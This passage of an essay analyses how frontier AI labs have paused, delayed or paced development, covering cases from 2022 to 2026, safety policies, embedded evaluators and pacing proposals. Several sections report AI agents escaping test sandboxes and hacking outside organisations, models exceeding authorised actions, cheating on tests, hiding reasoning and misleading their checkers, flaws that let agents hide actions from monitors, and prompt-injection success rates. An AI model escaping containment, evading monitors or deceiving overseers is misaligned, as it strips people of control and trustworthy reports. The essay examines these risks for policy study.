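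Labs also keep some research private. Each would benefit from reading its rivals' findings while hiding its own best work, and Gan's proof doesn't include a way to prevent this. It is much harder for an inspector to check that a lab has published all its findings than to check that it has published a particular paper.

The third problem, which Gan leaves out, is foreign rivals. If American labs published everything and slowed down, a Chinese lab could read their work and continue at full speed with its own chips. Sharing the work only among American labs would require thousands of people to keep it secret, and the more labs had access, the more likely somebody would be to leak it.

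Any lab, foreign or domestic, could use others' published work without sharing its own. Alexander's Dr. Amoral downloads everything and publishes nothing. Gan's proof doesn't cover him, because Gan assumes that every lab contributes to the shared frontier and that nobody does research outside it. Gan also assumes that labs with the same findings finish at the same time, whereas Bostrom expects differences in chips to keep some of them ahead.

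Meta and DeepSeek each released models while their main competitors kept theirs private, so neither case tests Gan's result. A lab that publishes alone helps its rivals and gets nothing back, and those rivals still have a prize to race for. A lab considering whether to publish its best capability research would therefore need to know whether the others will do the same, because publishing alone could have the opposite effect on safety.

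## What have labs done when they were ahead?

Leading labs have delayed products for months, but they have rarely stopped building more capable models, and those pauses lasted only weeks. Most of the training pauses of 2026 came after a lab's AI broke into another organisation's computers or escaped its test environment. OpenAI had the longest lead so far, in 2023, and used it mostly to work on products.

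### The chatbots that labs held back in 2022

Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it to the public until March 2023. In the meantime, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Time in 2024 that he suspected the decision to wait had been right, though he did not think it was clear-cut.

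Anthropic was probably not ahead in capability, even while it was holding Claude back. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and GPT-4 was considerably better than the first Claude. Google was also keeping LaMDA from the public. So by that autumn, three companies each had an unreleased chatbot or a stronger model, and none of them knew exactly what the others had.

OpenAI probably had the best language model in the world when it hurried to release a chatbot before its rivals. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had worried that a rival would release one before GPT-4 was ready, so they had their staff finish a chatbot based on an older model, which took about two weeks. Fudenberg and Koh describe this difficulty, in which labs that can't see each other's progress find it hard to hold back.

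Anthropic chose its delay in advance, though no accident had forced it to, and lost customers as a result. But the delay probably postponed the race to sell chatbots by only a few months, because OpenAI started that race anyway.

### OpenAI's year with GPT-4

OpenAI held GPT-4 back for about seven months after training finished. More than 50 outside experts looked for dangerous behaviour, and OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests more often. The group that later became METR tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire money or computing power without help, and found that it could not do so effectively.

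Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, built GPT-4 into its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, five weeks before OpenAI announced and released the model. Within days, the new Bing had told a newspaper columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Because people could already use GPT-4 through Bing while OpenAI was preparing its own launch, the seven months before that launch were somewhat less careful than they sound.

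OpenAI kept its lead despite the wait. GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for almost a year after its release, and no other company released a model as good until a year and a half after August 2022. OpenAI's actual lead was shorter than that, because its rivals also finished their models some time before releasing them. Still, no other lab has come as close to the lead of a year or two that the optimistic plans call for.

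OpenAI used the time to build a business. It sold access to GPT-4 to other companies, connected ChatGPT to outside services, and in November 2023 announced a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could read much longer documents. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but by November he told the Financial Times that work on it had begun. Caution could explain the delay, but a shortage of chips would explain it equally well.

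### The promise of 20 percent

In July 2023, four months into its lead, OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It gave this "Superalignment" team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had already secured. Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, another of OpenAI's alignment researchers.

In theory, this was one of the most useful things a leading lab can do. In Gan's model, a lab with little time gains more by moving chips to safety research than by pausing for a few extra weeks. OpenAI also did not have to slow down its other work to keep the promise.

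The promise was smaller than it sounds, though, because it did not cover chips OpenAI would buy later. If the company's computing power grew fivefold a year, 20% of the 2023 total would be 4% of the total after one year and less than 1% after two. OpenAI also did not specify how much the team would get each year, so its managers could put off the transfer without openly breaking the promise.

Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI's Superalignment team never came close to receiving the 20% of computing power it had been promised. Fortune cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, left that month, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny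 products".

OpenAI promised the chips to its safety team when GPT-4 had no public equal, and it kept that lead for most of the months in which it could have delivered them. Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 before those months were over, but OpenAI's comfortable lead until then had not been enough to get the team the chips.

### A pledge that depends on the lead

Anthropic made a stronger promise in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of public rules for handling increasingly dangerous models, committed the company not to train a model unless it could be sure in advance that its safety measures were adequate.

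Anthropic met this commitment by adding safeguards, not by stopping. It could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological weapons, so it released the model in May 2025 with stricter filters and security.

Bloomberg Businessweek reported that in February 2025, days before the planned release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior safety staff told Amodei that the model could help people create bioweapons if it lacked the right safeguards. Anthropic released the model on 24 February, so any delay the warning caused lasted about a week at most.

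Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer hold back if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to Time, the company now promises to delay development if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that unilateral promises to stop made little sense while competitors continued.

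That is a reasonable reading of the race models. In Fudenberg and Koh's strategy for pacing, the leader pauses while the trailing firm keeps going. A lab that stops when it is level with its rivals gives up its influence and does little to slow the frontier.

But the labs are usually about level. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro was at the top of Epoch AI's index when the new policy took effect, so by that measure the clause required nothing of Anthropic on its first day. If OpenAI adopted the same clause, both companies could truthfully say they had no significant lead, and neither would have to stop, however dangerous its models became. OpenAI's 2018 charter didn't cover a close race either. It applied when a careful rival was about to win, whereas Anthropic's clause applies to a lab that is well ahead.

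Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant, and an executive who wanted to continue could always assume that a rival had a better unreleased model.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and said it would not make the model generally available. It gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so they could repair their own software before attackers had a similar tool.

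The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has built a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. By the end of April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed it too, and OpenAI was already selling that model to ordinary customers, with blocks on dangerous requests.

So Anthropic's lead on this test lasted about three weeks. The organisations with early access had somewhat longer, because OpenAI's safeguards made it harder for a criminal to use GPT-5.5 in the same way. But Anthropic could not have kept the skill scarce for long, however carefully it chose its partners.

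Withholding Mythos Preview from the public also did little to slow Anthropic down. Its staff could use the model, and two months later the company released Claude Fable 5, a stronger model with safeguards. A company short of chips has a commercial reason to offer an expensive model to only a few customers, and outsiders can't tell how much this influenced the decision. But the decision does show that Anthropic was willing to delay sales of its most capable model because of test results, before anyone had misused it.

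### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their *sandbox*, the sealed-off environment they were supposed to work in, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Kahn (2026). It covered only the training that prepared models for release, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

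OpenAI also slowed the release of its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, which was not involved in the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's own safety rules. When OpenAI began releasing Astra in September, it gave only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

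The training pause was a response to a break-in, while the limits on Astra came from a rule OpenAI had written years earlier and from tests it ran before release. So the rule had some effect, but OpenAI was rewriting it at the same time. Most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were still theoretical.

Keeping staff was another reason to slow down. Several senior people responsible for safety and ethics had recently left OpenAI. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, pressing on would also have slowed OpenAI, because it would have lost researchers.

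OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access on 20 September. It then had teams of agents try to escape its restricted environments, so that it could find the weak points before another model did. The agents found previously unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said none of the routes would have let agents easily get online while hiding their activity from its monitors.

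OpenAI ended that pause after 11 days, resuming training on 1 October once it had made repairs and blocked internet access. It told the public on 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses they had found in a separate review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

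Eleven days is long enough to close known holes in a network, but very little time to find out why several models in a row had looked for ways around their restrictions. That question matters more for stronger models.

During the September pause, OpenAI's researchers also raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI halted the release in response on 28 September, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. If it filled the role planned for 6.1, customers waited between two and seven weeks longer than planned.

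### Anthropic's summer

After reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had hacked three organisations. Somebody had given the models internet access by mistake, so they had not escaped from anything, unlike OpenAI's agents.

On 14 August Anthropic said it would not need a pause on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Four days later OpenAI announced a pause. Axios called this a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public.

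The two labs differed less than it seemed, because both stopped part of their work after an incident and carried on with the rest. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted hacking tests by outside companies and paused some riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

### Six weeks without an incident

Anthropic's delay in training its next model is the clearest case of a leading lab slowing its training in advance. The company announced on 30 November that it had postponed the model's *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, from November to January. The delay was at least six weeks, and Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei attributed it neither to a security incident nor to a credible concern about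 one.

Anthropic used the time mainly to make its models harder to steal and to improve their alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders from the teams that build its models. It set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number suggests the company had plenty to do, though it doesn't show how serious the issues were.

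Amodei said that nothing in particular prompted the delay, and outsiders have only his word for this, but Anthropic was under a good deal of pressure. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. Earlier in November, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also mentions rumours that the company had found a way to use AI to break encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed the rumours, and some experts doubted them.

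Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Recent evidence supports him. Anthropic took about six weeks to match GPT-5.5 Pro and four months to match GPT-5.2 Pro, so a lab that really fell six weeks behind schedule could easily lose first place.

But a lab can keep making progress during a six-week delay in pretraining. It can continue later stages of training on models that have already been pretrained, perhaps including the unreleased ones that METR found at Anthropic. It can also use the chips set aside for the next model for other work, or add more chips and then train faster in January. Anthropic's finished model may therefore arrive less than six weeks later than it would have without the delay.

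The safety gain from time alone is also modest. By Gan's equation, a six-week pause at the start of the takeoff period would lower the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 71%, and an 11-day pause would lower it to 74%. These figures assume a 75% risk without a pause and leave out Anthropic's transfer of staff, which may do more good than the six weeks.

Anthropic said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, but no outside body decides whether the progress is enough. Still, this is a better kind of deadline than OpenAI's in September, because it requires meeting a higher standard, not only repairing what had just gone wrong.

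### How much does a 14-day wait cost?

In the same announcement, Anthropic adopted an experimental waiting period. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. The wait is meant to give people time to study a new model before Anthropic uses it to help build the next one.

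Waiting 14 days to use each new model delays research by much less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. If the new model makes research 20% faster than the old one did, the work the lab does in those 14 days would have taken 11.7 days with the new model, so the lab loses a little over two days.

Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. On the same assumption, a 90-day wait would set a lab back 15 days. If the new model instead doubled the speed of research, the 14-day wait would set the lab back seven days and the 90-day wait 45. So the rule would slow a lab most when its models were improving fastest, which is when people would most need the time.

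Two weeks is a short time for testing, compared with the roughly seven months OpenAI spent on GPT-4. The rule's value depends largely on whether Anthropic's researchers would extend the wait if they found a serious problem on the thirteenth day.

### Did the pauses cost the labs their position?

The 2026 cases differ in what the lab held back and why:

| Case | What the lab held back | What came before it | Length |
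|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | General release | Test results | Fable 5 followed after two months |
| OpenAI, August | Training for release, and its largest planned run | The Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside hacking tests and some riskier training | Three break-ins | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model's escape | 11 days |
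| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Public release | Test results | Replaced by GPT-6.2 in November |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks |

None of these cases has visibly pushed a lab out of the leading group. OpenAI's two training pauses totaled 25 days. At the recent pace of progress on Epoch AI's index, that is about one point, too small a difference for the index to detect reliably. GPT-6.2 Astra, released seven weeks after training resumed, was close to Claude Fable 5.2, much as the two companies' best models had been close to each other before the pauses.

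OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models instead of waiting for it. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after OpenAI's second incident, though it must have planned the launch well before the incident. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). All four came out before Anthropic announced its delay, so they aren't evidence of how Google responded to the delay.

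Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, has said that the company paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint and had the engineers secure its systems instead, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. The pause would have delayed products, but a company can recover more easily from a few weeks of postponed engineering than from losing its best customers.

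Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, less than two weeks after they began trading, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's price is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay, since they may have been reacting to the encryption rumours or something else. But the rise does count against the idea that investors will always punish a listed company for announcing a safety delay.

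Anthropic could also afford to wait. In August, its annual revenue was on track to reach about $65 billion, and customers could keep paying for its existing models during the delay, including Fable 5.2, which it had released three weeks before the announcement. Amodei wrote that holding back models had caused "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Whether Anthropic loses its place because of the latest delay will depend on what OpenAI and Google release in the first half of 2027.

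Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further and claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead to do what its mission required. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the record is mixed. He says Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that sets it back in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances that are hard to see from outside. The cases here fit Mowshowitz's description better. The first Claude and the six-week delay support Amodei's claim, but the company's decision to drop its pledge to pause is evidence against it.

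Labs lost the most by holding back products in 2022, when Google and Anthropic both had a chatbot but let OpenAI release one to the public first. Neither company had stopped its research. A lab may therefore risk more commercially by withholding a finished product in a new market than by delaying the training of its next model for a few weeks.

### When the best models stay inside

By November 2026, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI thought their companies' best unreleased models were too dangerous to release at all. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, based this on more than two dozen sources. Some of these employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models altogether.

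The employees had two main worries, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. One was that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, can teach a capable model to cheat on them, including by getting around its safeguards. The other was that the most advanced models increasingly hid their reasoning and sometimes gave misleading explanations that would satisfy the people checking them.

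Anonymous sources can't show how common these views were, and worried people have more reason to speak to a reporter. But the complaints match the companies' own reports. Altman said in August that OpenAI's unreleased models showed varying degrees of misalignment, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its models became harder to monitor as they grew more capable.

One option under discussion was to keep future frontier models for internal use. This would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but it is a strange use of a lead, because a lab that withholds a model and still uses it for capability research gives up sales without slowing its research. Its lead may even grow, and its rivals and the public will know less about how far ahead it is.

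It would also do little to reduce the danger from a misaligned model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in one of OpenAI's tests, and no customer had access to them. Anthropic accepts this. Its spokesperson said to Axios that a model can still be unsafe when only the lab's own staff use it, and added that Anthropic might delay releases or slow its work even if that proved costly. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could delay that company's releases.

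Anthropic's 14-day wait is one of the few measures so far that restrict how a lab uses a finished model internally. After two weeks, Anthropic can use the model to help develop its successor, even if it never releases the model to the public.

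## Does a safety-minded leader make its rivals safer?

Rivals have often copied a careful lab's public promises within months, but they have been slower to copy its practices. Several labs, including the careful one, later weakened their promises.

Anthropic calls its strategy a *race to the top*. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei defines this as showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them through the industry. He says it does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds an unsafe one. In his main example, which is recruitment, he asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

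A lab needs to be attractive for this to work, but Mowshowitz points out that it can be in second place. The argument therefore gives a careful lab little reason to seek a long lead. He also worries that some candidates praise a practice only because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Recruits respond to what they can see. A graduate with two job offers can compare published safety policies, but she can't easily find out what each company does when a test result threatens to delay a launch.

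### Which practices have spread?

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Under all three, the company lists dangerous capabilities, tests its models for them, and applies stricter safeguards when a model reaches a threshold.

Later that May, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish policies of this kind by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

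The design spread from one company to a large part of the industry in eight months. Anthropic's example probably helped, but it was not the only influence. The British government had asked leading labs to publish safety policies before its November 2023 summit, and the group that became METR was promoting the same idea, so OpenAI might have written its framework without Anthropic's example.

Some companies copied less than they had promised. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, signed at Seoul under its earlier name, Zhipu AI. It still had not published a framework two years later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies. Publishing a policy like a rival's also doesn't guarantee that a company will ever delay a product. xAI signed and published a policy, but the institute found no procedure linking a breach of the policy's thresholds to a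 decision about release.

In other cases, a copied policy did affect conduct. OpenAI limited the hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra under a framework it first published three months after Anthropic published its own. Two months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards against biological weapons, OpenAI added similar safeguards to ChatGPT agent. The two companies' models had reached a similar level of ability, so OpenAI may have been responding to its own test results rather than to Anthropic, but it already had a written rule for acting on those results.

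Retreats can spread in the same way. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Ten months later, Anthropic made its promise to pause conditional on having a significant lead. The Future of Life Institute reports that Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their pause pledges, and that all four companies have gradually reversed bans on military uses of their AI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that began to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

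The more lasting influence may come through legislation. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The early voluntary policies gave legislators a model, and the law would still bind Anthropic if it dropped its own policy.

### Evaluators inside the labs

The closest thing to a direct test came on 12 September 2026, when Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

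Apollo's assessment is fairly substantial. Six of its people will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company's intentions. They will examine whether training rewarded such behaviour, whether demanding tests bring it out, whether models have tried it inside OpenAI, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. The team can use unreleased models, training data and records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged.

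Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that their access falls short of Altman's pledge. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told the station that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees at all. None of the four can read the company's internal chat. An employee with those restrictions would miss most of their colleagues' complaints.

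OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. The terms also give Apollo some protection. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo verifies it independently, but Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

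Altman made his pledge so quickly that Anthropic's example very probably prompted it, but the agreements may have had other causes. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked them to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it had signed in the meantime. California also sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. That lawsuit would have given OpenAI reason to invite outside experts even if Anthropic had never done so.

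### Are the most capable labs also the safest?

In the latest grades from the Future of Life Institute, the three companies that have led in capability also rank highest for safety, though none of them does well in absolute terms.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
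| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not rated | F | F | F |

When the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, OpenAI had the most capable public model on Epoch AI's index, while Anthropic had the best safety grade. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Fable on that index in November.

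If a careful leader were raising safety standards across the industry, the companies below it should improve. Of the eight companies in both editions, only Meta's grade rose, and four fell. But the editions were only half a year apart, and the grades might have fallen further without a leader's example. The broad similarity between the capability and safety rankings doesn't show influence either, because rich companies can afford both large models and large safety teams, and the best-known companies get the most attention from governments and journalists.

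The grades come from seven experts, who reviewed evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic scored 2.66 and OpenAI 2.28, on a scale where a B is 3. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether these averages reflect a consensus or a few strong opinions.

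Ten of the indicators concern information sharing, which favours companies that publish a lot, even if the safeguards they describe are weak. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, and Mistral said that the framework did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The institute is also an advocate, and the announcements listed with Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* include a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. The evidence predates both the July attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's admission that its models had hacked three organisations.

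A newer rating tests how models behave instead of what companies publish. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often a model cheats to score well without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

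Google does far better on another test, in which attackers hide malicious instructions in material that the AI reads. Attacks on its Gemini 4 Argon succeeded within 15 attempts only 2.3% of the time, the best result of any model, compared with 94.3% for one of Nvidia's open-weight models. So even one tester's results don't produce a single safety ranking of models. Customers care about both faults, which gives every lab a commercial reason to fix them. Low scores on these tests are weaker evidence about dangers that customers never see, such as a model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

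Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes the tracker will start a race to the top. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings. However, Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and Gray Swan is developing new tests with Nvidia.

### How careful labs can make the race worse

OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start another frontier lab. Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, started xAI in 2023. He argued that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because people are an interesting part of it. Three years later, the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

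Each founder could sincerely believe that the existing labs were in the wrong hands, and the result was more labs. Epoch AI has data on how long rivals took to match five of OpenAI's records, and Anthropic was the first to match three of them. Without Anthropic, those three leads would have lasted longer, but nobody knows how much longer or whether OpenAI would have used the time well. Anthropic's founders might also have stayed at OpenAI and made its models better.

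A careful lab also needs money, which can make it wary of limits. In July 2024, Anthropic said it would support SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful AI models, only if legislators amended it. Among other things, it wanted to remove the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After legislators changed the bill, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the governor vetoed it. Anthropic gave policy reasons for its position, and no public evidence shows that investors dictated it. By late 2026, soon after its shares began trading on the stock market, Anthropic was asking Congress for a speed limit, which suggests that investors don't always get their way.

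Jacob Coxon's resignation drew wide attention to the other part of the objection, that labs race because they distrust one another. Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had spent a total of three years working on the early stages of training at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

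Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* translates a thread in which Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the danger. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understood it well, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first. If staff at two labs both reason this way, each lab speeds up because it distrusts the other.

Coxon, who had been at Anthropic for only four months, told Axios he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat a competitor, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He expected it to happen as the pressure grew. He gave up money to say this, since he left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, but that shows only that he believed it.

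Neither company immediately answered the Associated Press, which wrote Fortune's article. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded that Coxon was correct, that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", though he believed it was trying its best. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reads the exchange as evidence of a trap in which everyone thinks the risk is real but nobody thinks they can stop alone.

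Hubinger was speaking for himself, and his estimate of extinction risk was a personal judgment, not a measurement. The exchange is better evidence about motives than about the size of the risk, since two people who had worked at the same lab and agreed about the danger drew opposite conclusions about whether to stay.

### A letter from inside the labs

Coxon was hopeful about agreements between labs, and many of his colleagues had already asked for help making them. In their late July 2026 open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", employees of frontier labs urged the American government to support international work on tools for pacing AI, because each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

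The letter had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and the count later rose to 1,386. Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. An early count found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and Google DeepMind. The employee totals came from LinkedIn and presumably include salespeople and accountants, so these percentages are a poor guide to the share of researchers who signed. Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously missing.

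The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so the letter was open both to people who wanted to stop immediately and to people who thought a slowdown would probably never be necessary. Mowshowitz thinks this made the letter effective. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to be catastrophic, thought the letter understated the danger. The letter shows wide support inside the labs for having the ability to slow down, but it doesn't show how many people there would support using it.

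### Proposals for slowing down together

In his first essay on pacing, published on 12 September, Amodei called for embedded evaluators, coordination within the industry, and global cooperation. In his second, from the end of November, he set out five elements for a federal law, which Mowshowitz lists as risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full *recursive self-improvement* (AI that builds better AI with hardly any human involvement), and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

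The common standards that OpenAI proposed in late 2026 would hold a lab back only until it had sufficient safeguards for the next level of capability. A lab that prepared those safeguards quickly could continue at full speed, whereas Amodei's speed limit would still apply to it.

In 2025 Hassabis suggested an international research centre for AGI, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, with a separate watchdog similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The watchdog could set common standards and check whether labs meet them. Governments would have to create it, and the earlier American plans for international control of atomic energy are a discouraging precedent.

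By December, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI. All would create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models, but only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with pacing, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The act would let the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, limit how fast companies' capabilities grow, or the chips and other inputs they use. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which in practice would let it ban fully automated AI research. The bill has one Republican sponsor, and most of it would take effect 18 months after passage. If the best models kept improving at their recent pace, they would gain about 21 points on Epoch AI's index in that time, more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

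### What the White House Accord leaves out

Six companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to four layers of safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties, but Hashim and colleagues report that the White House office responsible for superintelligence has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

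Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because it does not limit how much computing power a company may put into capability research. Each lab still gains as much as before from getting ahead. In his model, audits can reduce the risk by making a lab more careful at a given speed, but only up to a point. If a rule made all three labs spend 25% of their computing power on safety, five times the usual share, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. If the labs also followed a common rule on speed, it would fall to 4.1%.

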